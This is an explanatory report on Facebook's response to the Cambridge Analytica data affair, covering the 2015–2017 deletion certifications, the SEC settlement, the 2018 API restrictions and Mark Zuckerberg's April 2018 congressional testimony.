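# Facebook's response to Cambridge Analytica and Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to Congress

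## What Facebook knew and what it asked for, 2015 to 2017

Cambridge Analytica, the American arm of the British company SCL Group, was a political data firm that worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump before it collapsed in 2018. In 2014 and 2015 it paid a researcher at the University of Cambridge for personality scores and personal details of about 30 million American Facebook users, most of whom had never installed the researcher's app. Facebook found out in December 2015, told the researcher and the firm to delete the data, and accepted their assurances that they had. Facebook did not tell the affected users or its investors until March 2018, when two newspapers were about to publish the story. The outcry led Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, to testify before the Senate and the House on 10 and 11 April 2018, where he had to explain why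 Facebook had accepted the firm's assurances.

### Kogan's app and the friends permission

The researcher was Aleksandr Kogan, a social psychologist who had taught at Cambridge since 2012. Facebook already knew him. He wrote about ten academic papers with its current and former employees, according to Facebook's *Questions for the Record* (2018), the company's written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee. He built his Facebook app in 2013 for his own laboratory's studies.

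SCL specialised in information operations, the military use of information to influence a target, and its clients included the British and American defence departments. Christopher Wylie was its research director from 2013 to the end of 2014. Wylie wrote in *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie* that SCL created Cambridge Analytica with money from the American billionaire Robert Mercer, and that SCL's staff did the new company's work because it had no staff of its own. Wylie helped to arrange the deal with Kogan and also ran a firm, Eunoia Technologies. In 2018 he became the whistleblower whose documents brought the affair back into the news.

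In June 2014 Kogan's company, Global Science Research (GSR), agreed to supply personality scores for people in 11 American states. Cambridge Analytica covered the costs, about $800,000 according to *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018). The money went to Qualtrics, a survey company, which recruited people at three or four dollars each to answer a personality questionnaire and log in to the app with their Facebook accounts.

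The fullest public account of what happened next is a complaint against Facebook by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019), the agency that polices what American companies tell investors. About 270,000 people took the survey, and Kogan used their answers to give each of them a personality score. The app also collected their names, birth dates, genders, locations and "page likes", the pages of companies, politicians and others that they had liked. It collected the same details about their friends. Kogan then worked out which likes tended to go with which survey answers and used the pattern to predict scores for the friends, who had not taken the survey. Finally, he matched the scores to Cambridge Analytica's database of voters.

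The friends' data came through Facebook's application programming interface (API), which outside software uses to request data from the company. A setting called the friends permission let an app collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it, unless those friends' privacy settings prevented it. Facebook users had around 340 friends on average in 2014, according to a Guardian figure repeated in Gawker's *Ted Cruz Bought Personal Data on Tens of Millions of Americans*. At that average, 270,000 people would have about 92 million friends in total, without allowing for friends in common or privacy settings. Facebook's own estimate in April 2018 was up to 87 million people. The company also raised its count of installations to 305,000 worldwide in evidence to the House of Commons of Canada.

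In April 2014, Facebook stopped giving new apps access to data about users' friends, but it let existing apps keep that access until April 2015. Kogan's app dated from November 2013, so it kept its access. He collected the data for Cambridge Analytica in the summer and early autumn of 2014.

Kogan's laboratory first ran the app as the CPW Lab App, under terms that promised academic use. For the commercial work he renamed it the GSR App, and its new terms, which Wylie had emailed to him, allowed GSR to sell users' data. Facebook's login screen linked to those terms. The app became "thisisyourdigitallife" only in late 2014, though Facebook and the press have used that name for every version. Kogan maintains that a few hundred people used this last version and that none of their data went to Cambridge Analytica, so the familiar name probably belongs to the one commercial version that was not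 involved in the sale.

Under a second agreement, of January 2015, Kogan supplied data on about 30 million users in all 50 states: names, birthdays, genders, locations, scores, and likes for about 500 pages that Cambridge Analytica had picked. By his estimate those likes were some 4 percent of the total. The SEC gave the price as £200,000, Kogan as £230,000. Wylie's firm, Eunoia, got a fuller copy, with every page like for the American users. (The SEC described a buyer of just this kind and called it only "Company A".)

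All of this broke Facebook's Platform Policy, the rules every app developer has to accept. Since at least 2012 the policy had banned developers from selling user data or passing it to anyone who meant to profit from it.

Facebook was itself bound by a consent order, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had charged in 2011 that the company deceived users by breaking its privacy promises. The 20-year order became final in July 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how well it protected users' information and from overriding their privacy settings without express consent, and it required a privacy programme with regular outside assessments.

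### The September 2015 warning

Some Facebook employees distrusted Cambridge Analytica before anyone at the company, by Facebook's own account, knew of Kogan's sale. According to a Guardian report archived by News Sniffer, an employee asked colleagues on 22 September 2015 what rules applied to political consultancies that scraped Facebook (collected its data with automated tools) to match profiles to campaigns' voter lists. The employee suspected many firms and thought Cambridge Analytica, a "sketchy (to say the least) data modeling company", was the most aggressive on the conservative side. A week later, an email described scraping by several companies' apps as "likely non-compliant" with Facebook's policies, Digital Trends reported.

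The emails became public in August 2019, when Facebook and the attorney general of the District of Columbia agreed to release them. Grewal (2019), Facebook's deputy general counsel, replied in *Document Holds the Potential for Confusion* that the warning rested on rumours from a competitor of Cambridge Analytica, and that an engineer had looked into it and found no evidence of scraping. He said that the matter had nothing to do with Kogan and that Facebook did not know of Kogan's sale until December 2015.

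He seems to be right on the narrow point. A scraper takes what anyone can see on a profile, while Kogan used a permission from Facebook to collect data that people had shared with their friends. But the warning is still relevant to how Facebook behaved three months later. The SEC noted that the same employees, who worked in political advertising, repeated their concern about scraping after the Guardian's report. By then Facebook was about to accept a promise from a firm that its own specialists thought disreputable.

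Wylie has suggested an even earlier date. He told British MPs that Facebook slowed the app down around July 2014 because it was pulling so much data, and that Kogan then talked to Facebook's engineers (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). Wylie had heard this only from Kogan and said he did not know whether it was entirely true. Even if it is, the engineers would have learned only that an app was collecting a lot of data, which the API then permitted, and not that Kogan was selling the results.

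### Deletion requests and certifications

On 11 December 2015 the Guardian reported that the Cruz campaign was using psychological profiles based on tens of millions of Facebook users, in an article that Raw Story republished as *Ted Cruz using firm that harvested data on millions*. When the newspaper put its findings to Facebook before publication, a spokesperson said the company was investigating and would take "swift action" against firms that misused people's information, including banning them and making them destroy the data. Other outlets covered the story the same day, including Fortune, where Leswing (2015), in *Ted Cruz’s Secret Weapon*, described a little-known data company inside the campaign. Facebook did not initially make its confirmation of the allegation public.

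That confirmation took a few days. On the day the article appeared, a Facebook employee who administered the Platform Policy contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica. Both acknowledged that Kogan had used an app to collect user data, turned the data into personality scores and given the scores to the company. The employee concluded that this broke the policy, told both to delete the scores, and told Kogan to delete everything the app had collected. Facebook also removed the app.

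Facebook also had a possible source of information among its own employees. Joseph Chancellor, who co-founded GSR with Kogan, had started work there as a researcher on 9 November 2015, a month before the article. Facebook later told senators that it had found no link between his job at Facebook and his work for GSR.

Over the next sixteen months Facebook collected certifications, signed statements that the data no longer existed. What the signers admitted changed along the way.

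| Date | Who | Form | Data in question | Claim about deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Kogan and Cambridge Analytica | Replies to Facebook's enquiries | Personality scores only | Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted what it received |
| June 2016 | Kogan | Certification attached to a settlement agreement | Scores, plus names, birthdays, locations and some page likes | Kogan said he had deleted all the app's data |
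| After a letter of August 2016 | Wylie | A form with a box to tick, returned by post | Any data that GSR had collected | Wylie certified that he had destroyed it |
| April 2017 | Cambridge Analytica | Certification | Scores and the underlying Facebook data | Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted the data |

The June 2016 document should have worried Facebook most. In it, Kogan admitted that he had sold the underlying data on about 30 million people as well as the scores, which contradicted what he and Cambridge Analytica had both told Facebook six months earlier. Facebook therefore knew that the firm's first account was false, and that its first assurance that the data had been deleted was based on that account. Cambridge Analytica did not sign a corrected version until ten months later, after the presidential election.

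Wylie's certification is the best described. Facebook's lawyers wrote to him in August 2016, eight months after the Guardian's article, although by Kogan's account Wylie's firm had received the most complete copy of the likes. Wylie was travelling and left the letter unanswered for weeks, so he cannot have signed before the late summer of 2016. He told the Observer, in an interview that Fudzilla quoted, that Facebook only wanted him to "tick a box on a form and post it back". He said the company did not chase him for a reply and that nobody examined his computers afterwards.

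Facebook's first public account made this process seem faster than it was. In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, Grewal (2018) wrote that when the company learned of the violation in 2015, it removed the app and demanded certifications, which Kogan, Wylie and Cambridge Analytica all provided. The post does not make clear that the last certification arrived in April 2017. Three months after the post, Facebook used the looser phrase "written certifications or confirmations" in answers that appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2018).

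A certification gives Facebook a document to sue on if the signer has lied, but it doesn't prove that anyone deleted anything. People can copy a file without leaving a mark on the original, and the only witness to the deletion is the person with a reason to keep the data. To learn more, Facebook would have needed someone to search the firm's servers and backups and trace where copies had gone. There were several places to search, since Kogan acknowledged sending data or results to his own laboratory, to colleagues at the University of Toronto and to Eunoia, as well as to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook sought a forensic audit of Cambridge Analytica's systems only in 2018, by which time British investigators were ahead of it.

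Even honestly deleting the files might have left most of their value intact. Wylie compares a derived score to an English translation of a French text, which keeps the information after the original is gone, and he says that Cambridge Analytica trained its models on Kogan's data. A firm could erase every name and like and still keep the formula that predicted personality from likes. Facebook told senators in October 2018 that the certifications also covered "any derivatives", which made the promise broader and, if anything, harder to check.

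Cambridge Analytica has always maintained that it complied. In a statement that The Register (2018) printed, the company said that it deleted all the data it had received from GSR once it realised how GSR had obtained it, and that it used none of the data for Trump's campaign. Facebook could not confirm or refute this in 2017.

Facebook had reasons to ask again. During 2016, its employees shared a video in which Cambridge Analytica's chief executive described targeting voters by personality, and Facebook's lawyers discussed a Washington Post article on the firm's use of psychological tests and "likes". From August to November, members of Facebook's political advertising team could see that the firm was naming its Facebook and Instagram audiences after personality traits. This does not prove that the firm was using Kogan's data, since it could have built such audiences from its own surveys.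 But the firm was a paying customer advertising on Facebook's own service, and the "swift action" of December 2015 had not included closing its account. Facebook did not bar the firm from buying advertising until March 2018.

### What investors, reporters and regulators heard

The SEC alleged in July 2019 that more than 30 Facebook employees had learned that Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica in breach of the policy. It said they included senior managers in the communications, legal, operations, policy and privacy groups. It did not name Zuckerberg among them.

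The SEC's case against Facebook concerned the wording of the risk warnings that listed companies must include in their annual and quarterly reports. On 28 January 2016, weeks after Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had confirmed the transfer, Facebook warned investors that if developers were careless "our users' data may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed". It kept to such hypothetical language through three annual and six quarterly reports. The SEC objected that the warning, though true as a forecast, gave the impression that nothing of the kind had yet happened on any scale.

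According to the SEC, Facebook's reports stayed the same even though many people knew about the incident, mostly because nobody was responsible for making sure that what they knew reached the reports. Facebook relied on people at quarterly meetings to raise matters for disclosure. Several people who knew about Kogan attended, but the subject never came up. The staff who monitored breaches of the Platform Policy did not see the draft passages on data misuse, and neither the auditors nor the outside lawyers who advised on disclosure heard about the incident. The SEC charged that Facebook "knew, or should have known" that its reports were misleading, a standard that can be met by showing carelessness.

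The press statements are harder to blame on poor procedure. In November 2016, reporters began asking what had happened to the investigation Facebook had announced the year before. The communications group knew the answer, but from February 2017 it referred reporters to Cambridge Analytica's own statement that it "does not use data from Facebook". In March it told reporters at least twice that "Our investigation to date has not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing." The Intercept's *Facebook Failed to Protect 30 Million Users From Having Their Data Harvested* quoted that statement on 30 March 2017. The SEC later used the same 30 million figure. By the time the article appeared, Facebook had held Kogan's signed admission for nine months.

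The SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019) announced that Facebook had agreed to the payment and accepted a court order against further violations. The penalty was less than a day's revenue for the company, which took in $55.8 billion in 2018. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and because it settled, no court tested them. But some of the most important facts do not depend on the SEC, because Grewal had already conceded in a March 2018 post that Facebook learned of the violation in 2015 and had relied on certifications since.

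Facebook told regulators no more than it told investors. When asked whether it had notified the FTC in 2015, Facebook replied that the consent order did not require it to, and that Kogan had collected his data from people who authorised the app and from friends whose settings allowed it. The reply did not address the sale of the data. Damian Collins, who chaired the British parliamentary committee that questioned Wylie, complained that Facebook had not told the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, either. His remarks are on the Canadian parliamentary record at openparliament.ca.

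### Zuckerberg's 2017 remarks

It is less clear when Zuckerberg himself found out. Senator John Thune asked in writing when Zuckerberg learned of the breach of Facebook's policies, and when he learned that Cambridge Analytica had not deleted the data. Facebook answered in June 2018 but gave a date only for the second, March 2018.

Zuckerberg's sworn deposition to the SEC on 19 February 2019 shows that in January 2017 he asked colleagues to assess Cambridge Analytica's claims about its influence on elections. An article in the online magazine Motherboard had prompted the request, according to Engadget's *SEC deposition shows Zuckerberg misled Congress about Cambridge Analytica timeline*. The SEC released the transcript in 2022 after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, as Kint (2026) recounts in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*.

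In autumn 2017, Zuckerberg prepared a public statement on Russian interference in the 2016 election. According to Silicon UK's *Zuckerberg ‘Removed Speech Reference To Cambridge Analytica’*, his draft listed "organizations like Cambridge Analytica" among the foreign actors Facebook was looking into. Mezha.Media reported that in the broadcast he spoke only of "organizations like the campaigns". He testified that he was advised against naming organisations, according to the Reuters account in The Star's *Facebook held back on naming Cambridge Analytica in 2017* (2022). Redactions in the transcript hide why he had wanted to mention the firm.

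*Testimony reveals that Zuckerberg misled Congress over Cambridge Analytica* (2022), by the campaign group The Citizens, treats the cut as proof that he personally knew by 2017 that the firm was a serious threat, and contrasts it with his October 2019 testimony to a House committee. He first told the committee that he learned of Cambridge Analytica in March 2018, then acknowledged that he had been aware of it earlier as an entity. The draft shows that he was thinking about the firm six months before the scandal. It is weaker evidence that he knew about Kogan, because he had listed Cambridge Analytica among possible foreign meddlers, which he could have done after reading the firm's boasts in the press. By then, though, Facebook had held the firm's own certification for about five months, and any of the 30 or more employees who knew about the sale could have told him.

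## The suspensions and the new limits on apps, March and April 2018

On 16 March 2018 Facebook suspended SCL, Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Wylie. The next day the New York Times and the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, published Wylie's account of what the firm had done. In the suspension notice, Grewal wrote that Facebook had received reports "several days ago" that some of the data still existed despite the certifications. He did not say who had sent the reports, but they had come from journalists, as in 2015. Five days later Zuckerberg said that Facebook had learned of the problem from the Guardian, the New York Times and the British broadcaster Channel 4.

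### The dispute over the word "breach"

Grewal counted only the people who had downloaded Kogan's app, not their friends. The newspapers included the friends and gave a figure of 50 million accounts, which DW's *Facebook bans data firm Cambridge Analytica* (2018) repeated on 17 March. That morning Grewal updated his notice to call the claim of a data breach "completely false". He wrote that users had chosen to sign up to the app, that "everyone involved gave their consent", and that nobody had broken into a system or stolen a password.

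He was right that nobody had broken in, because Kogan had used the friends permission as Facebook designed it. The claim about consent is much weaker, because nobody had asked the friends, who made up nearly all of the people affected. Their privacy settings had merely not blocked the collection, as Grewal had acknowledged in his notice the day before. Even the people who installed the app had seen it described on Facebook as "a research app used by psychologists", although its terms allowed Kogan's company to sell their data.

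Facebook soon stopped pressing its claim that there had been no breach. *Cracking Down on Platform Abuse* (2018), which it published on 21 March, referred to a breach of "the trust people place in Facebook", though not of its security. Zuckerberg still defended part of the original position when he took reporters' questions on 4 April. In Facebook's transcript, *Hard Questions* (2018), he said that Kogan had broken people's expectations but "that people chose to share that data with him".

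### Wylie's suspension

In a Twitter post that Snopes reprinted, Wylie objected that Facebook had suspended him "for blowing the whistle" on something it had known about for two years. Carole Cadwalladr, the journalist who led the Observer's investigation, called the decision "unconscionable". Facebook told CBS News that Wylie was refusing to cooperate until it restored his account, which it would not do because he had said that he "exploited Facebook to harvest millions of people's profiles". *Why Facebook Suspended the Accounts of the Cambridge Analytica Whistleblower* (Meyer, 2018) reported both sides and added that Wylie had also lost his Instagram account.

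Facebook had grounds to suspend him, since his firm had received the fullest copy of the likes. But it had known enough about his role to demand a certification from him in August 2016, and it suspended him only when he was about to go public. Because of the standoff, Facebook also lost the help of someone who could have told it where copies of the data had gone.

On 4 April a reporter asked Zuckerberg whether he had known of Cambridge Analytica's role in Republican politics in 2015. He said he had not. Facebook had not banned the firm then, he said, because as he understood it, the firm was not using any Facebook services and became an advertiser only for the 2016 elections. His answer does not explain why Facebook later accepted the firm's advertising.

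### Zuckerberg's statement and the promised investigation

Zuckerberg said nothing in public until 21 March. By then Facebook had lost some $50 billion in market value, according to Quartz, which printed his statement in full and noted that it contained no apology. He called the affair a breach of trust between Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and Facebook, and between Facebook and its users. He apologised on 25 March in full-page advertisements in American and British newspapers. *Mark Zuckerberg Asks For Forgiveness With A Full-Page Newspaper Ad* (Morris, 2018) quotes him as writing, "I'm sorry we didn't do more at the time."

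The statement's main promise was to investigate apps. Facebook would examine every app that had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 changes, and fully audit any that looked suspicious. It would ban developers who refused an audit or who had misused personally identifiable information. Zuckerberg also promised to tell everyone affected by such apps. For future cases, Facebook's own post that day promised only to tell "everyone who used" an app it had removed. In Kogan's case, notifying only the app's users would have missed nearly everyone whose data he took.

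A Reuters reporter asked on 4 April why Facebook had not audited apps years earlier. Zuckerberg answered that the company had thought its job was to provide tools and that people were largely responsible for how they used them, a view he now considered too limited. A Bloomberg reporter pointed out that the data could be anywhere by now. Zuckerberg conceded that Facebook would not find every misuse, but expected to uncover a lot of it and to discourage developers from misusing data in future.

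### How many people were affected

Several figures were circulating by April, partly because they measured different things. The smallest was the number of people who installed the app. Facebook first said 270,000, Zuckerberg said around 300,000 on 21 March, and the company later settled on 305,000. About 30 million was the number of American users whose data Kogan supplied to Cambridge Analytica. Newspapers estimated that the app had harvested 50 million profiles, a figure Zuckerberg stressed Facebook had never issued.

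On 4 April, Facebook published its own estimate that the app could have reached at most 87 million accounts worldwide. Facebook had no logs showing when the app had requested each person's friends, so its analysts worked out the longest friend list each installer could have had during the period and assumed that Kogan had collected the data when the list was that long. They then counted each account once. Zuckerberg was "quite confident" that the true number was no higher and said that it could well be lower.

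About 70.5 million of the 87 million were in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*. Kogan's 30 million is less than half of that. The two figures are compatible because Facebook was estimating what the app might have collected, while Kogan was describing what he had delivered. But Facebook blurred the difference by announcing that the information of up to 87 million people "may have been improperly shared with Cambridge Analytica".

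Zuckerberg also told reporters, "We don't know what he sold to Cambridge Analytica." Facebook may have stopped trusting Kogan's word by then, but Zuckerberg did not mention the signed admission about the 30 million.

### What apps could get before and after

On 4 April Facebook also announced nine changes to its data practices. *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, by the company's chief technology officer (Schroepfer, 2018), described the changes, and *API and Other Platform Product Changes* (Archibong, 2018) gave developers the technical details. The table shows the main changes and the new limit on basic login data that Facebook had promised on 21 March.

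| Channel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Events | With one user's permission, an app could read about events that the user hosted or attended, including private ones, and see the guest list and the posts on the event's wall | No guest lists or wall posts, and access only for apps that Facebook approves |
| Groups | An app could read a closed group's content with the permission of one member or administrator, and a secret group's with an administrator's | Facebook and an administrator must both approve the app. It gets no member list, and sees who wrote a post only if that person allows it |
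| Pages | Any app could read the posts and comments on any page | Only approved apps can |
| Facebook Login, without App Review | Public profile, email address and friend list | Name, profile photo and email address |
| Facebook Login, with App Review | Likes, photos, posts, check-ins and similar data, and also religion, politics, relationships, education, work, and what people read, watched and listened to | Stricter review for likes, photos, posts and check-ins. No app can request the rest |
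| Apps that a user has stopped using | The app could go on requesting the user's data | Access ends after three months without use, unless the user authorises the app again |
| Search by phone number or email address | Anyone with a person's number or address could use it to find their profile | Facebook switched the feature off |
| Call and text history | Facebook's Android apps uploaded logs, including the times of calls, from users who had opted in | Facebook deletes logs older than a year and stops collecting details such as call times |

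Schroepfer's other changes included closing an older Instagram API and Partner Categories, a product through which outside data companies offered ad targeting on Facebook.

By 2015 Facebook had closed the route that Kogan used, and Zuckerberg said on 21 March that the company had taken the most important steps years earlier. The new limits dealt with other ways that apps could get people's data. Access to events and groups was the most similar to Kogan's case, because one person's permission could still give an app information about other people. Facebook had left this smaller version of the same weakness in place for three years after ending the friends permission. Zuckerberg told reporters that anything of this kind should now be "more restricted".

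An approved app could still ask its own users for their likes, which Kogan had used to produce his personality scores, and could still pass that data on. Zuckerberg promised that developers would have to sign a contract before asking for posts or other private data, but a contract, like a certification, depends on the developer keeping its word. The three-month limit stopped an app from requesting more data but did not remove what the developer had already copied.

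Apps that used the events and groups APIs lost access on the day of the announcement, and their developers could not apply to get it back because Facebook had paused App Review. App Review reopened on 1 May, according to *Day 1 of F8 2018* (Papamiltiadis, 2018). Developers of apps that worked with pages kept their access and had 90 days from the reopening to apply.

The search feature had exposed far more people than Kogan's app. People who already had lists of phone numbers or email addresses could enter them one by one and collect the matching public profiles. Facebook limited how many searches an account could make, but scrapers spread their searches over hundreds of thousands of internet addresses to stay under the limit. Schroepfer wrote that scrapers could have collected the public profiles of most people on Facebook this way. Users could opt out of such searches, but the default setting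 allowed them.

In his written statement for the 10 April hearing, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg (2018) said that Facebook had discovered the abuse two weeks earlier and shut the feature down when it found out. By those dates, the shutdown came about a week after the discovery.

Facebook itself, not outside developers, collected the call and text logs from people's phones. Schroepfer said a review had confirmed that the company did not collect the content of messages.

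On 9 April Facebook began showing users a notice at the top of their News Feeds, with a link to a list of the apps they had connected to their accounts. The notice also told people whether Cambridge Analytica might have received their data. Most of them had not heard from Facebook about this before.

### Researchers lose access

University researchers who had used the same APIs to study Facebook from outside lost access to data along with the app developers. Bastos and Walker (2018) pointed out that Facebook had introduced several of the limits in February, before the scandal broke, so Cambridge Analytica cannot fully explain them. Facebook acknowledged on 21 March that some of its changes "were already in the works".

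In the open letter *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, Bruns (2018) and other social media researchers argued that the restrictions protected Facebook's business as much as its users. They said that with the APIs closed, the company would decide who could study it, and critical work would suffer first. The Conversation reported that a call for examples of research that had depended on platform data drew more than 120 studies, on subjects from the organisation of protests to the spread of misinformation. Bruns and the others asked for a separate research API, open to any university researcher whose project an ethics board or data protection agency had approved.

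The obvious objection to a research API is that Kogan was himself a university researcher, and his app had first run under academic terms. David Vaile, chair of the Australian Privacy Foundation, told The Conversation that researchers had not properly faced up to what went wrong, and doubted that anyone could reliably protect supposedly anonymous data. A research API with its own terms would at least have made the move from academic to commercial use a clear violation, but Facebook would still have had to check what researchers did with the data to catch it.

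Facebook had made its own offer on 9 April, two weeks before the letter. In *Facebook Launches New Initiative to Help Scholars Assess Social Media's Impact*, Schrage and Ginsberg (2018) announced a commission of scholars that would choose research projects on elections and democracy, with money from seven foundations. Facebook would have no right to approve the findings, but the data would stay on its servers and its staff would review each request for it. The focus would be "entirely forward looking", which put the 2016 election outside the programme's main purpose.

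Bruns and the other signatories welcomed the plan but thought it too narrow. They recalled that Twitter had accepted only six of more than 1,300 applications to a similar scheme in 2013. By 2019, Facebook's programme had selected some 60 researchers from 30 institutions, according to *Facebook joins research on social media impact on elections* (2019).

Access has since become harder in some respects. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, closed its widely used monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. In the European Union, however, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to public data, and since 29 October 2025 researchers have also been able to request data that is not public, Verdict reported.

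In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission announced its provisional view that both companies were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. It thought their procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Both companies disputed the findings, according to Tar's *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals* (2025).

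On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on two other complaints in the same case, about how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* includes nothing on researchers' access, so that part of the case is apparently still unresolved.

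## The Senate and House hearings of 10 and 11 April 2018

On the afternoon of 10 April, Zuckerberg testified before a joint hearing of the Senate's Commerce and Judiciary committees, whose 44 members made up nearly half the Senate. Each senator got five minutes, and Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, ruled out a second round. WGBH (2018) reported that Zuckerberg spoke for more than four hours. The next morning he appeared before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where members had four minutes each. The preliminary transcript, House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Facebook* (2018), lists 54 members as present.

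Senators had so little time that they could press a vague answer only once or twice before a colleague took over, usually with a different subject. Zuckerberg could also defer questions, and in the Senate Commerce Committee transcript he told at least fifteen senators that he or his team would follow up. Members of the two chambers later sent more questions in writing, over 2,000 by Facebook's count.

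Richard Durbin's turn shows how this affected the questioning. He asked whether users knew that their information sometimes went far beyond their friends, and that people had made money from it. Zuckerberg offered to explain how Facebook had set up its platform for developers, which the committees needed to understand. But Durbin had three minutes left and other questions to ask, so he told Zuckerberg to explain it in writing. The written reply describes tools that let users download their data and manage their apps, but it does not mention the friends permission.

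### Zuckerberg's account

Zuckerberg opened his Senate testimony with an apology, which he repeated almost word for word in the House. He said Facebook had not taken "a broad enough view of our responsibility", and "it was my mistake, and I am sorry." He told the senators that for Facebook's first ten or twelve years he had thought its job was mainly to build tools, and that he now believed it also had to make sure people used them for good. John Thune, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said Wired magazine had counted 14 years of such apologies and asked how this one was different. Zuckerberg said that people would judge the company by its results.

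Bill Nelson, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, asked why Facebook had not told the 87 million people affected. Zuckerberg replied that once Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted the data, "we considered it a closed case." He said that believing the firm was a mistake and that Facebook should have done a full audit. Nelson also asked whether Facebook had an ethical obligation to notify users, and Zuckerberg did not directly answer. He said Facebook had not told the FTC either, for the same reason. He told Thune that he would act differently today.

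The "closed case" explanation does not fit well with what Facebook did after December 2015. The company kept collecting certifications for another sixteen months, including the one in which Kogan admitted the larger sale. It would hardly have done so if it had thought the matter was over. The senators could not easily have pointed this out, because the SEC did not publish its account of Kogan's admission until fifteen months after the hearing.

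Zuckerberg was less apologetic about whether Facebook had complied with its FTC consent order. Jerry Moran, whose subcommittee oversaw the FTC, quoted the order's requirement that Facebook get users' "affirmative consent" before sharing their information with third parties. He asked how the consent of 300,000 people could cover 87 million. Zuckerberg said that Facebook believed it had complied. He said it had explained to people that apps could bring in some of their friends' information, and in his view they had agreed to this by signing up. He said that the system "basically worked as it was designed" but that the design "was not good".

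Soon afterwards Dean Heller asked whether the 87 million were victims, and Zuckerberg said he thought so, because they had not wanted a developer to sell their information. The two answers are compatible if people agreed to the collection but not to the sale. But it is hard to argue that joining Facebook was affirmative consent to data collection by any app a friend might install years later.

When asked about harmful content, Zuckerberg usually answered that artificial intelligence would improve. He told Thune that Facebook's software already flagged 99 percent of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material it removed before any person saw it. Hate speech was harder to detect because it depends on nuances of language, but he was optimistic that AI tools would handle some of those nuances in "a 5- to 10-year period". By late 2020, Facebook reported that its software found about 97 percent of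 the hate speech it removed before users complained. That figure excludes hate speech that Facebook did not remove. In January 2025, Meta decided to wait for users' reports before acting on less serious violations.

### The correction about advertising

Dianne Feinstein, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, asked why Facebook had not banned Cambridge Analytica in 2015. Zuckerberg said this was one of the first questions he had asked his team. He said the firm was not an advertiser or running pages at the time, "so we actually had nothing to ban." He had given reporters much the same answer six days earlier.

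After a break in the hearing he took it back. His staff had told him that Cambridge Analytica did start advertising later in 2015, "so we could have in theory banned them then", and he said it was a mistake not to have done so. (He attributed the question to Patrick Leahy, but it was Feinstein's.)

To his credit, Zuckerberg corrected himself the same afternoon, before anyone else had caught the error. But the mistake was about the most obvious question in the affair, and he had been repeating it for almost a week. The correction also did not explain why Facebook had kept the firm as a customer until March 2018.

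Sheldon Whitehouse then asked whether Facebook would also ban the same people if they set up a "Cranston, Rhode Island, Analytica". Zuckerberg said that was the intention. Whitehouse also asked about Cambridge Analytica's certification, and Zuckerberg described an email from its chief data officer, followed "later" by what he believed was a full legal contract. He did not mention that this second document came in April 2017.

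### Weak questions and good ones

In the best-known exchange of the two days, Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could sustain a business in which users do not pay, and Zuckerberg answered, "Senator, we run ads." The transcript shows that Hatch had just spent a minute explaining how Facebook earns money, though the clip alone makes him look as if he had never wondered. He had mocked people who professed shock that Facebook and Google used data for advertising, said that "nothing in life is free", and argued that free websites may extract value in other ways if they are open about it. His question was most likely a lawyer's set-up for the point about regulation that he made next.

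Brian Schatz's question better deserves its reputation. He asked whether he would get an advertisement for the film Black Panther if he was "e-mailing within WhatsApp" about it. WhatsApp is a messaging service, and it encrypts messages so that Facebook cannot read them, as Zuckerberg told him. Schatz then asked whether the two systems might exchange information without a person being involved. This follow-up was better than the clip suggests, because WhatsApp had announced in 2016 that it would share users' phone numbers and some activity data with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Zuckerberg answered only about the content of messages.

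Other questions rested on misunderstandings. Deb Fischer multiplied a press report of 96 "data categories" by two billion users and asked how many of the resulting 192 billion data points Facebook stored. The report was about the audiences advertisers could choose from, not the data Facebook keeps on each person. Heller asked whether Facebook had ever drawn a line on selling data to advertisers, although Zuckerberg had already explained to John Cornyn that advertisers choose an audience and Facebook shows the ads without handing over the data. Heller then said that Facebook had sold data to Cambridge Analytica, but the seller was Kogan. Ted Cruz misstated the law when he said that Facebook's legal immunity for what users post depended on its being a "neutral public forum", a condition that the statute does not contain.

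Some questions were clumsy but worth asking. Roy Blunt struggled to ask whether Facebook followed people from one device to another, and Roger Wicker asked more simply whether it could track their browsing after they had logged off. Zuckerberg gave neither senator a clear answer, either because he did not know his own product well enough or because he preferred not to discuss it. Facebook confirmed in its replies in the printed record that it links information across devices and receives data about visits to other websites whether or not the user is logged in.

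Senator Richard Blumenthal did the most to undermine Facebook's account of events. Zuckerberg agreed with him that Kogan had deceived the company. Blumenthal then produced the terms of service for Kogan's app, which allowed GSR to "sell, licence (by whatever means and on whatever terms)" the data it collected. Zuckerberg had never seen them. He said that the App Review team was responsible for checking such terms and that nobody on it had lost their job over the affair. He conceded that it appeared Facebook should have known about a term that broke its own rules. Blumenthal called this "willful blindness" and said it violated the consent order, which Zuckerberg denied.

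Kogan disclosed his right to make the sale in the terms, and anyone at Facebook who read them could have seen the conflict with the Platform Policy, though the terms do not show that Facebook knew of the sale.

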